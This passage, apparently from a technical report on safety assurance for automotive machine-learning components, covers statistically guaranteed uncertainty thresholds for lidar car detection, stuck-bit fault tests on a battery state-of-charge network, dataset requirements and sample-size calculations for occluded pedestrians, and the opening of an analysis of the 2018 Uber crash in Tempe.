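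Some boxes are wrong, because they contain no car or misplace one, and a wrong box can make the vehicle brake for nothing. The detector therefore rejects boxes that it is uncertain about. Patel and Jung try two measures of uncertainty:

- The spatial measure is 1 minus the average overlap (IoU) between the networks' boxes, so it rises when the networks disagree on a car's position or size.
- The existence measure is 1 minus the average confidence of the four networks. If three networks report a car with a confidence of 0.9 and the fourth reports nothing, the measure is 1 − 2.7/4 = 0.325.

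A box whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold $\tau$ does not reach the software that plans the vehicle's path. The performance target limits the errors among the remaining boxes:

$$A(\tau) = \text{average over frames of } \frac{\text{wrong boxes accepted}}{\text{all boxes accepted}} \le \alpha$$

A frame with no accepted boxes counts as zero. Patel and Jung set $\alpha$ at 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and added two looser limits of 5% and 10% to find out where the data would allow a verdict. They recorded all five before calculating any results. They did not derive the limits from an acceptable crash rate, because they leave that derivation to the vehicle level.

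### A threshold with a statistical guarantee

Patel and Jung choose the threshold with a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Learn then Test* (2021). It has three steps:

1. The engineers fix a list of candidate thresholds in advance, from the strictest to the most lenient.
2. For each candidate, they measure the error share on a set of recorded frames. They then calculate an upper bound on the probability of a result this good if the true share were above the limit. The candidate passes if the bound is at most 5%.
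3. They choose the last candidate that passes before the first one fails.

There is at least a 95% probability that the chosen threshold keeps the true error share within the limit. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that this kind of guarantee does not depend on the model's quality or the form of the data's distribution. If the detector is poor, the threshold will be very strict, or no threshold will qualify.

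The guarantee holds only if the frames are independent of one another and the frames the vehicle records later come from the same distribution as those used to choose the threshold. A threshold chosen in clear weather therefore has no guarantee in rain, even if the detector and the requirement stay the same.

### Four outcomes and what to do about them

Patel and Jung test a threshold in another condition by applying it unchanged to frames from that condition and calculating a 95% confidence interval for the error share. The outcome depends on where the interval lies relative to the limit. The intervals below are invented examples for a limit of 1%.

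| Outcome | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | 0.2% to 0.8% | Use the threshold, provided that enough real cars still reach the planning software |
| Not applicable | 1.4% to 2.6% | Choose another threshold, restrict the ODD or the function, or add a safeguard elsewhere in the vehicle |
| Not determined | 0.5% to 1.9% | Record more data and treat the condition as unverified |
| No threshold selected | None, because even the strictest candidate failed in the original condition | Record more data there, or ask the vehicle-level engineers to renegotiate the limit |

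"Not determined" means that the data are compatible with both a pass and a failure, either because there are too few of them or because the true error share is close to the limit. The result is easy to misread as "no problem found", but a safety case can't use it as evidence that the target is met.

If engineers set a separate threshold for rain, the vehicle has to detect when it is raining, and the error budget has to include the rain sensor's errors. A single threshold for all conditions avoids this, but it has to be strict enough for the worst condition, so it will reject more real cars in the others.

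The confidence level also applies to each outcome separately. A safety case that relies on ten outcomes at once would have to divide the 5% error probability by ten, which widens every interval and makes "not determined" more likely.

### Results at long range, in rain and on another dataset

Patel and Jung used two public collections of driving recordings, KITTI and nuScenes, and compared three pairs of conditions in both directions:

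- near and far cars, divided at the median distance of the detections, which was 34.8 metres on KITTI and 21.4 metres on nuScenes;
- clear weather and rain on nuScenes, in daylight only;
- KITTI and nuScenes, each with a detector trained on that dataset.

They treat long range and rain as potential triggering conditions. The change of dataset serves as a control because the sensor, location and detector all change at once.

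They repeated each comparison with five random divisions of the frames. If every frame is treated as independent, 168 of the 240 outcomes were either "applicable" or "not applicable". At the 1% limit, only the transfer of the spatial threshold from nuScenes to KITTI failed in all five divisions. Two transfers between distances failed in some divisions, and no transfer between weather conditions failed. At the 10% limit, thresholds chosen for near cars failed for far ones, and thresholds chosen in clear weather failed in rain. Both failures occurred for at least one uncertainty measure in at least four divisions. In the opposite directions, the thresholds always passed.

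The detector met the 1% limit only at thresholds that accepted at most 29% of the correct boxes. This makes the passes less reassuring, because an empty frame counts as zero errors and a detector that rejects everything would meet any limit. On nuScenes, the detector found only 40% of the labelled cars before it applied a threshold, and keeping 29% of those would leave about one labelled car in nine. Patel and Jung therefore want engineers to test, under the same conditions, a second target for the share of real cars that reach the planning software.

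### Why a common quality measure misses the failures

Developers often judge an uncertainty measure by its AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the wrong boxes rejected against the correct boxes lost. A value of 0.5 means the measure separates wrong boxes from correct ones no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. All four transfers below failed at the 10% limit in at least four divisions.

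| Transfer | AUROC | Share of wrong boxes before the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

The AUROC fell at long range. In rain it rose slightly, but the error share among accepted boxes went from 9% to 17%. There were more wrong boxes to begin with, and they were spread differently over the frames. The spread affects the error share because a wrong box counts as 10% in a frame with ten accepted boxes but 100% in a frame where it is the only one.

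The scale of the uncertainty values shifted between the datasets. The median spatial uncertainty of a correct box was 0.23 on nuScenes but 0.12 on KITTI, so a threshold that accepted 8% of the wrong boxes on nuScenes accepted 25% on KITTI. An engineer who used AUROC to support the requirement would have concluded that the detector had improved.

### Frames, recordings and the meaning of "rain"

These results all treat frames as independent, but neighbouring frames are not. Patel and Jung argue that a whole recording, about 20 seconds on nuScenes, should count as one observation unless someone shows that its frames are independent.

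When they counted this way, only 5 of the 240 outcomes gave a verdict. All five were "applicable", on nuScenes at the 10% limit. At the 1% limit, each condition would need at least 299 recordings to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it, even if none contained an error (the segmentation dataset case explains this kind of calculation). The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes, of which 24 show rain in daylight. These may not be fully independent, because some come from the same drive.

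The frame-by-frame results are still useful as warnings, because they show that the error share rose in these recordings and suggest which conditions to record next. But they don't have the stated 95% confidence, so a team can't use them to show that the detector meets its target. The forward link from the 1% limit to a test result should therefore include the condition used to choose the threshold, the condition used to test it, the number of independent recordings and the share of correct boxes that remained.

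The label "rain" is another weak point. A scene counts as rainy if its text description contains the word, so the label does not show how hard it rained or whether the road was merely wet. The rainy and clear scenes also differ in location and traffic. Patel and Jung therefore say only that the changes they measured accompany the failures, not that they cause them.

Labelling errors can make a difficult condition look safer than it is. Herd and colleagues deliberately moved results from clear days into the group for fog at dawn, and the estimated performance in fog rose. The effect was stronger than in a group with plenty of data because there were few correctly labelled fog results to outweigh the mislabelled ones.

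Even a perfect rain label would not explain why the detector does worse. *Uncertainty Representation in a SOTIF-Related Use Case with Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Patel and Jung, 2025) lists two possible weaknesses in rain and fog. The lidar may perform worse, or the network may have had too little training data from such weather. As with the missed pedestrians in Burton's table, each weakness would need a different remedy.

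### A battery estimator that must not read too low

An electric car's battery management system tracks the state of charge, the percentage of the battery's capacity remaining. It cannot measure this directly, so it estimates it from voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the system may keep charging a full battery, which can overheat and in extreme cases catch fire.

A table in *Safety Management of Automotive Rechargeable Energy Storage Systems* (2018), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, links the requirement back to hazards. An estimate that is too low, or stuck at one value, can lead to overheating or the release of gas from the cells. The table lists no hazard for an estimate that is too high. A safety requirement on the estimator should therefore treat the two directions of error differently.

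In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), Skoglund, Warg and colleagues at RISE, a Swedish research institute, use an AI-based estimator to explore how an independent assessor could combine ISO 26262 with ISO/PAS 8800. Like NHTSA, they connect underestimation with the most severe hazard, which they describe as battery gas entering the passenger compartment. They do not set a numerical limit on the error, but other researchers do. *Toward Enhanced State of Charge Estimation of Lithium-ion Batteries*, for example, evaluates an estimator against a limit of ±5%.

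The network comes from *Li-Ion Batteries State-of-Charge Estimation Using Deep LSTM* (Wong, Bosello and colleagues, 2021). It is an LSTM, a type of network that carries information forward from earlier inputs. The version under test takes 300 successive measurements covering 30 seconds and outputs one percentage.

A conventional program, the monitor, would check the voltage and temperature and block an estimate that could lead to overheating. It is a safety cage like the one in SMIRK, but without a neural network. ISO 26262 covers the monitor, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the network that produces the estimate. Engineers can place the strictest requirements on the monitor, which is simpler, only if it can respond to every way the network might fail. Otherwise, some of the safety requirements stay with the network.

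### Stuck bits in three inputs

Skoglund and colleagues tested the network by corrupting its inputs. Each input is stored as a 64-bit number, and they forced one bit at a time to stay at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge of the battery. They did this for 62 bits in each of the three inputs, which makes 62 × 3 × 2 = 372 faults. For each fault, they compared the network's estimates with its estimates for clean data.

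Voltage faults caused the largest deviations in the estimates, followed by current faults and then temperature faults. Faults in the bits that determine a number's rough size had much more effect than faults in the bits that hold its last digits. With bits stuck at 0, the temperature values changed the most but affected the estimates the least, so the size of the change in an input did not predict its effect.

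The effect also depended on how full the battery was. With bits stuck at 1, voltage faults mattered most below about 44% charge, current faults above about 73% and temperature faults below about 33%. Skoglund and colleagues attribute this pattern to how computers store numbers. A bit stuck at 1 has an effect only when it would otherwise be 0, which depends on the input value, so this part of the sensitivity comes from the number format rather than from anything the network learned.

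The same format makes some faults much easier to catch than others, although the paper does not draw this conclusion. The software scales every input to between 0 and 1. For values above 0.25, a tested size bit stuck at 1 either has no effect or raises the number to 1 or higher. For example, a scaled voltage of 0.4 can become 1.6, which a simple range check would reject. But a bit stuck at 0 can turn 0.9 into 0.225, which looks like a normal reading from a nearly empty battery. If the network has learned that a low voltage usually means a low charge, it will probably underestimate the charge, which is the dangerous direction.

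### What the battery test leaves open

Martin Skoglund expects some sensors to develop faults during a car's lifetime. He concludes from the test that the network "was really not that robust" (Min, 2025, *Your electric car doesn’t use AI for battery charging yet*). The large deviations support his conclusion, but without a limit on acceptable deviation, nobody can say which of the 372 faults the estimator tolerates.

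The error measures also do not match the hazard. Skoglund and colleagues use the absolute deviation and the root mean squared error, which both give the same error for an estimate 10 points too high as for one 10 points too low. To connect the results with the requirement, they would have to keep the sign of the deviation and report the largest underestimate.

The recordings cover only discharging, whereas overcharging happens while the battery charges. Skoglund and colleagues believe the results also illustrate what would happen during charging, and they point out that if the estimate is too low at the end of a drive, the error could carry over into the next charge. This is plausible, but an assessor would want a test with charging data.

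They name three AI-specific concerns for an assessor to examine, besides the usual checks on sensors and the quality and continued validity of the training data.

| Concern | Faults to consider | Experiment in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Does monitoring during operation detect abnormal behaviour? | Stuck or oscillating signals | None |
| Does the network's output match the expected output on test patterns? | Stuck signals and constant offsets | Stuck bits |
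| Does the system respond properly to impossible sensor values? | Values outside the valid range | None |

The stuck bits cover only part of the second concern. A stuck bit distorts a reading, but the reading usually still changes, unlike that of a sensor frozen at one value. Skoglund and colleagues plan to test more types of fault and the monitor itself.

The monitor needs testing because it relies on voltage, the input whose faults disturbed the network most. If a fault affects only the network's copy of the voltage, the monitor receives the correct value. But if both use the same faulty sensor, the monitor may accept an estimate that agrees with the wrong voltage. An assessor should therefore check whether the monitor has its own sensor.

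### Faults to list and scenes to sample

The battery estimator has only three inputs, so testers can make a fairly complete list of input faults. They could fairly easily repeat all 372 faults at five temperatures, for a total of 1,860 runs. They could also add noise in steps. *StateFormer* (2026) does this for another battery model, adding 1% to 5% noise to the current and voltage. It reports almost no change in error, but that would not show whether the model can cope with a stuck bit, so a requirement that a model be "robust" means little unless it names the disturbance.

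Temperature is just as easy to vary, but its effect differs between estimators:

- *State-of-Charge Estimation of Lithium-Ion Batteries Based on the CNN-Bi-LSTM-AM Model* compares three models at −20, −10 and 0 °C, and all have their largest errors at −20 °C.
- In *An approach of state-of-charge prediction for lithium-ion batteries*, which covers 0 to 40 °C, the error is smallest at 0 °C (1.86%) and largest at 10 °C (2.56%).
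- *Evaluation of a hybrid battery digital twin for joint SOC–SOE estimation* uses data from real driving and finds that accuracy falls as the air gets warmer, though it warns against treating this as a general trend.

Engineers who know how temperature affects one estimator therefore still have to test the next one.

The list of inputs also leaves out the battery's condition, such as its age and the type of cell. Wong and colleagues tested a second network and measured average errors from 0.31% for one type of cell to 2.68% for another, which had only one example in the training data. Thousands of readings from one discharge cover only one cell on one occasion, just as the frames of a recording cover only one street. To support a claim about all batteries of a given model, the testers would have to count cells or discharges rather than readings.

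Nobody can list the contents of a lidar scene in this way. Two rainy streets differ in drop size, traffic, spray from other cars and reflections from the road. Patel and Jung can only sort recordings into categories and sample from them, so their result for "rain" applies to the mix of rainy scenes they sampled.

The battery test provides better evidence that a factor has an effect. The testers changed one bit and kept everything else the same, so the deviation can have no other source, whereas the rainy and clear lidar scenes differ in several ways. However, Patel and Jung compare their results with a limit set in advance, at a stated level of confidence, and the battery study has no such limit.

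Each group of testers could adopt what the other does well. The battery testers could set a limit on underestimation and count how many discharges stay within it. The lidar testers could add simulated rain to clear recordings, so that only the rain changes, though they would have to show that the simulated rain affects the lidar data as real rain does.

Neither improvement would explain why the network reacts as it does. Skoglund and colleagues suspect that it weights its three inputs differently, but they cannot see how. It may rely little on temperature because temperature hardly changes during a discharge. If so, training on more varied temperatures could make it more sensitive to faults in the temperature sensor. Testing this would require retraining the network. A later section covers methods for finding causes.

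## A segmentation dataset: from a cause of failure to a data requirement

Developers who suspect that a shortage of training images causes a failure need to write dataset requirements that specify what to collect, how much, and how to check the delivery. Under ISO/PAS 8800, these requirements must trace upward to the AI safety requirements. The BSI use case includes five dataset requirements but shows little of the analysis behind them. Engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm published a framework for that analysis in November 2025 and have since revised it. Some of its examples concern semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or person.

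Suppose a woman stands behind a parked car with only her head and shoulders visible, and the network assigns those pixels to the car. The developers suspect that the training images contain too few partly hidden people. Such failures are common. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) reports that one detector missed 27% of the largely hidden pedestrians in KITTI recordings, compared with 3% of the fully visible ones.

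### Six stages and nine properties

The Qualcomm framework follows the dataset lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800, which has six stages:

1. The team writes the dataset requirements.
2. It designs the dataset, choosing between recorded, synthetic and altered images and deciding what to note about each one.
3. It collects and labels the data.
4. It verifies the dataset by checking it against the requirements.
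5. It validates the dataset by checking that it serves its purpose in realistic scenarios.
6. It maintains the dataset as roads, vehicles and the ODD change.

In the example of the woman behind the car, verification would check whether the supplier delivered the images of hidden pedestrians that the team ordered, and validation would check whether a network trained on those images finds people like her. A dataset can pass verification but fail validation if the team ordered the wrong images.

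The framework also lists nine safety properties from the standard: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. A complete dataset covers the input space, plausible disturbances and the scenarios that matter for safety. A dataset for a car that drives at night would be incomplete without night images. Independence means that no information leaks between datasets, as can happen when the training and test data contain neighbouring video frames or the same city streets.

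Completeness and representativeness can conflict. If a team adds thousands of hidden pedestrians, the dataset becomes more complete but less representative, because hidden people are more common in it than on the road. The team therefore has to report the miss rates for hidden and visible people separately, or weight them by how common each group is in traffic.

In the revised version, the Qualcomm engineers rate well-known public datasets by how well their makers document each property. KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset all have explicit evidence of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability, but only partial evidence of accuracy, completeness and representativeness. For independence, the engineers found partial evidence for KITTI and none for the other two. A dataset with a poor rating may still be good, since the ratings only cover documentation, but a team that downloads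 one of these datasets has to supply the missing evidence itself.

### One missed pedestrian in four analyses

The framework compares four methods of finding what is wrong with a dataset. The applications to the woman behind the parked car are illustrations.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), experts imagine deviations from what should happen by combining each parameter of a system with guide words such as "no", "less" or "part of". Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied this method to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*. They divided the path from the light source to the algorithm into seven locations with 52 parameters, which they combined with 17 guide words. Working through the 884 combinations took a year and produced 947 meaningful entries. The guide word "part of" led them to objects that are partly hidden, and "in front of / behind" to objects that are completely hidden.

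In a dataset, "less" could mean that there are too few hidden pedestrians, and "wrong" that someone labelled the woman's head as part of the car. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) includes an entry of this kind for the labelling step, with human error as the cause and a sanity check of the labels as one remedy. Zendel and colleagues chose HAZOP partly because it works even when engineers know little about a system. But it depends on the experts' judgement and does not rank the 947 entries by importance.

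A fault tree, the kind of diagram Pai used for the aircraft, works in the opposite direction. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) explains that the tree's logic gates connect a top event to the component faults behind it. The top event might be that the car hits the woman. An AND gate below it would require both the camera's network and the radar to miss her. Below the network's miss, an OR gate would list possible causes, such as too few hidden pedestrians in the training data or wrong labels.

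The tree shows what else has to go wrong before the data shortage causes harm, and engineers can use it to calculate probabilities. If the network misses 27% of hidden people and the radar misses 10%, then 2.7% go undetected by both, provided that the failures are independent. But the same parked car may block both sensors, and then the figure could be as high as 10%. Engineers also can't assign a probability to the shortage itself, because it is either present in the dataset or not, so they have to measure how often the network misses hidden people. A fault tree also doesn't help with hazards that nobody has thought of.

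Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through a system or process step by step and asks how each step could fail. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues) provides a template for an eleven-step machine learning pipeline that begins with collecting data requests and then the data. A follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues), relates the resulting documents to the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448, which could help a team use an FMEA entry as a backward link.

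Engineers usually score each failure for its severity, how often it occurs and how likely it is to go unnoticed. With invented scores from 1 to 10, the entries for the woman might look like this:

| Step | Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Lack of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Drivers record mostly wide roads without parked cars | 9 | 6 | 8 | 432 |
| Label data | Annotators skip people if only the head is visible | 9 | 4 | 7 | 252 |

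The product ranks collection as the first problem to work on. But it doesn't account for how the two failures combine. The annotators may skip most of the few hidden people the drivers did record. The framework lists such interactions as a weakness of FMEA. The scores are also often guesses, and *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) warns readers not to reuse the values in its example.

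System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes how engineers turn hazards into constraints. They then ask whether a hazard could arise if a control action is missing, wrong, badly timed or stopped too early, and why that might happen. In the car, the missing action is braking. The same reasoning applies to the development team, where a manager might release a dataset with too few hidden pedestrians because the only feedback was an average score.

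Most STPA users do not go this far. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that all the studies it surveyed treated a whole component as the smallest unit of analysis. It proposes modelling every stage of machine learning as a control loop, because developers cannot fully identify a root cause in data collection from operational failures alone. However, STPA takes expertise and generates many scenarios, which are hard to rank.

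The four methods could lead to four different dataset requirements:

| Method | Possible finding | Possible dataset requirement |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | A pedestrian is completely hidden and then emerges | Video of people from fully hidden to fully visible |
| Fault tree | One parked car can block two sensors | Simultaneous camera and radar recordings of hidden people |
| FMEA | Annotators skip people if only the head is visible | A rule for labelling small visible parts, and a check of samples |
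| STPA | A manager relies on an average score | The degree of occlusion recorded for each person |

None of the methods shows that a shortage of hidden pedestrians made the network miss the woman. In the KITTI recordings, occluded pedestrians were also farther away on average (16.9 metres against 13.2), so distance could explain some of the misses. To test whether the shortage was a cause, the team would have to add hidden people at the same distances, retrain the network and count the misses again.

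### A hands-off function and nine requirements

In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, a companion paper from Qualcomm, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) trace a case from a learning problem to a list of requirements. The case concerns a function that lets a driver take both hands off the wheel on a motorway. A learned component checks whether the car is on a motorway. If the car is on a similar road next to one, the component may mistake that road for a motorway and offer the function where it is unsafe.

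Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by its severity, how often the situation occurs and how well people can control it. This hazard gets the rating QM (quality management), below the lowest of the four safety levels, because the driver is responsible for activating the function only where it is safe. Abbaspour and colleagues argue that the component still needs safety analysis, although a team could conclude otherwise from this rating. Under ISO 21448, a hazard with the same severity and controllability requires an assessment of the remaining risk, which they assume to be too high. Their cause tree, a diagram similar to a fault tree, leads back to a latent learning problem.

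They then derive nine AI safety requirements. The component must combine GPS, camera and radar, classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. Its accuracy may differ by at most 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas and between dry and wet roads. If its confidence falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and slow down. Other requirements cover sensor calibration and map updates. Finally, the team estimates the remaining risk from tests and compares it with a target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, the team tightens the requirements, for example by raising the confidence limit from 0.80 to 0.85.

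Two of the error limits in this case differ by a factor of 1,800. At five classifications per second, the component makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% allows 1,800 errors in that time, but the other limit allows only one. At 100 km/h, one error in ten hours amounts to 1,000 errors per million kilometres. The target seems to permit only one undesired event over that distance, so at most one error in 1,000 may lead to such an event. The team would need evidence for that ratio, which depends on drivers as well as on the component.

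The case also doesn't specify what training images to collect. Its cause tree ends at a learning problem, but all nine requirements concern the component's performance or how the car monitors it. Abbaspour and colleagues state that ISO/PAS 8800 emphasises a clear link in both directions between each AI safety requirement and its dataset requirements. Here, such a link might lead to a requirement for images of roads that run beside motorways.

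### Three dataset requirements and their tests

The Qualcomm dataset framework contains requirements at this lower level. Three of its dataset safety requirements (DSR) are:

- DSR 01: the real-world test dataset must include at least 2,200 frames.
- DSR 02: the training and validation datasets for segmentation must contain at least 10,000 fully annotated images.
- DSR 03: the data must include pedestrians with occlusion of up to 70%.

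Reviewers test DSR 01 by checking whether it is unambiguous, feasible and verifiable, among other qualities. In the November 2025 version, they also check that it traces to a functional safety requirement and a software safety requirement, which are two levels of ISO 26262. This check can confirm that a link exists, but it doesn't explain why the number is 2,200. An AI safety requirement with a stated miss rate could explain the number, because a miss rate determines how many test samples the team needs.

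The framework's tests for DSR 02 use two techniques from software testing. The first tests typical values. Datasets of 11,000, 12,500 and 15,000 annotated images pass, and datasets of 5,000, 7,500 and 9,000 fail. The second tests values near the limit, where 10,000 annotated images pass and 9,999 fail. Two further cases have enough images but too few annotated ones, such as 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated, and also fail.

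There are thirteen such cases, but a team delivers only one dataset, so the cases test the program that counts the images. None of them shows whether a dataset of 11,000 images should pass if 10,500 are annotated. It contains more than 10,000 annotated images but is not fully annotated.

The framework also suggests using experience to guess which errors a network might make. Its example is a network that mistakes shadows for obstacles, which the team would test with synthetic images and recordings of known difficult cases. The same technique would suit DSR 03, because engineers already know that hidden pedestrians are difficult cases.

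A dataset can pass all three requirements without supporting the claim that the network finds hidden people:

| Requirement | Data that would pass |
|---|---|
| DSR 01 | 2,200 successive frames of an empty motorway |
| DSR 02 | 10,000 correctly labelled images without a single pedestrian |
| DSR 03 | One pedestrian who is 70% hidden, if the team sets no minimum number |

It is easy to produce a milder version of such data by accident. Suppose the test data contain 2,200 pedestrians, of whom 44 are largely hidden. At the miss rates from the KITTI recordings, the detector misses about 65 of the visible people and 12 of the hidden ones. Its overall miss rate is 3.5%, which would satisfy a limit of 5%, although it misses more than a quarter of the hidden people.

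### The number of samples behind a miss rate

A team can work out how many samples it needs from the miss rate it wants to claim. Suppose the true miss rate is $p$. The probability that the network finds all of $n$ independent pedestrians is then $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$, the team needs enough samples to make this probability at most 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

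For a miss rate of 5%, the result is 58.4, so the team needs 59 samples. For 1%, it needs 299. If the team wants to allow for a few misses, it needs more:

| Misses allowed | Samples to claim less than 5% | Samples to claim less than 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The team must choose a row before the test. If it plans for 59 samples, sees a miss and continues to 93, the procedure as a whole no longer provides 95% confidence. The smallest test is also hard to pass. A network with a true miss rate of 2%, well within the 5% limit, has only a 30% chance of finding all 59 people, so a developer who is confident in the network might still prefer a larger test.

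These numbers apply to each condition for which the team makes a claim. Four degrees of occlusion in daylight, at dusk and at night make 12 conditions. A miss-rate limit of 5% in each requires 12 × 59 = 708 pedestrians, and a limit of 1% requires 3,588. If the 2,200 frames of DSR 01 each showed a different pedestrian, spread evenly across the conditions, there would be 183 per condition. With no misses, that would support a limit of about 1.6% in each. In the example with 44 largely hidden people, even a perfect result would leave a possible miss rate of 6.6% for them.

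A sample-size calculation of this kind links the dataset requirement to the requirement above it. "At least 299 hidden pedestrians at dusk" follows from a limit of 1% and a confidence of 95%, so if the limit changes, the number must change too. But the calculation applies only to test data. No comparable formula shows how many training images a network needs to detect the woman behind the car, so the figure of 10,000 images in DSR 02 has to be based on experience or on trials with datasets of different sizes.

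### Why successive frames are not separate samples

The formula requires independent samples. Successive video frames, like the lidar frames, are not independent, because a tenth of a second later the same woman is still standing behind the same car in the same light.

At 10 frames per second, a camera records 2,200 frames in 3 minutes and 40 seconds. If these frames come from 11 recordings of 20 seconds each, a cautious team would count them as 11 samples. Even if none of them contains a miss, 11 samples show only that the miss rate is below 24%.

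A common formula from survey statistics covers the cases in between. If each recording has $m$ frames and the correlation between the results of two frames from the same recording is $\rho$, then $n$ frames are worth roughly this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If 2,200 frames come from recordings of 200 frames each, even a correlation of 0.1 between frames in the same recording reduces them to the equivalent of about 105 independent frames, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces them to about 22. A team that wants to claim more than 11 samples, one per recording, would have to measure the correlation on its own recordings.

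*Occlusion for Free* deals with the problem by counting people. Its test data include 269 detections of heavily occluded pedestrians but only 107 different people. At distances of 5 to 10 metres, there are 26 detections of 10 people. The paper calculates its confidence intervals by resampling pedestrians rather than detections, and it notes that the interval for this range is wide. Even if a detection test on 10 people had no misses, the result would still be compatible with a miss rate of 26%.

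DSR 01 would be more useful if it counted encounters with different pedestrians in different places. Even these encounters are not always independent. If a team films 59 people behind the same row of parked cars on one afternoon, the result supports a claim only about that street on that afternoon.

### People who are more than 70% hidden

Applying DSR 03 depends on how the team measures its 70% limit. *Objective Bicycle Occlusion Level Classification using a Deformable Parts-Based Model* (2025) points out that datasets of cyclists typically grade occlusion subjectively, with levels such as "low", "partial" and "heavy". With subjective grading, two annotators could place the same person on different sides of the limit. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) instead calculates visibility from labelled pixels, and separates people hidden by objects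 from people hidden by other people.

The percentage also doesn't specify which part of the body is hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that detectors perform worst when the lower body is hidden, typically by a vehicle. A dataset could meet DSR 03 with people whose left or right side is behind a lamp post or a wall, and contain hardly anyone like the woman behind the car.

DSR 03 sets no requirement for occlusion above 70%, and this limit is more likely to exclude shorter people. If we ignore perspective, the 90 cm high bonnet of a parked car hides about half of an adult who is 1.75 metres tall and 82% of a child who is 1.10 metres tall. DSR 03 therefore covers the adult but not a child standing in the same place.

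The gap matters more the longer a person stays mostly hidden. An adult who walks out sideways from behind a van at 1.4 m/s, with a body half a metre wide, goes from completely hidden to 70% hidden in about 0.1 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 1.5 metres in that time, so it makes little difference if the network misses the person during this phase. But the child behind the bonnet may stand there for several seconds before running into the road, and no data requirement covers the 20 cm of head visible to the camera.

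Labelling can make this worse. If annotators don't label people above the 70% limit, the child's head becomes part of the background in the training images, and the network learns to ignore heads above bonnets. If the test data is labelled the same way, correctly detecting the child is counted as a false alarm. The team could avoid both effects by labelling all visible people, or by marking those above the limit as areas to ignore in training and testing.

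The 70% limit may still be reasonable, since at some point too little of a person is visible for any camera to detect them. But the vehicle-level engineers need to know that there is no evidence that the network detects people who are more than 70% hidden. They could require the car to slow down beside parked vehicles, so that it can stop in time when a child becomes visible, and link this speed limit to DSR 03.

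## Two failures on public roads traced back: the Uber crash in Tempe and Waymo vehicles passing school buses

Accident investigators trace harm back through its causes to the requirements, data and tests that should have prevented it. Outsiders can do much the same for two failures of self-driving cars in the United States, using public documents. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. In autumn 2025, driverless taxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, started driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, though they hit nobody.

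A link in the chain is missing if, for example, a company knows about a scenario but has no requirement for it. A link is inadequate if the requirement exists but does not deal with the problem. A careful reader of the company's records can find a missing link, but finding an inadequate one usually takes an argument or an experiment. Outsiders often can't tell the two apart, because companies publish few of their requirements and tests.

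### The last six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, published a detailed timeline of the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving software was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) in the right-hand lane. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to supervise. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the car's left, where there was no crosswalk.

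| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
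| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

The software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h), and she died at the scene.

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the woman was moving sideways towards the car's lane. An object in the class "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still. When her class stayed "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment, the software expected her to travel along the lane.

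A correct classification would have helped only partly. The NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians, and the software did not assign a goal to people outside crosswalks. The software could still predict a crossing from a person's speed and direction, but only if it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian.

### A one-second delay before braking

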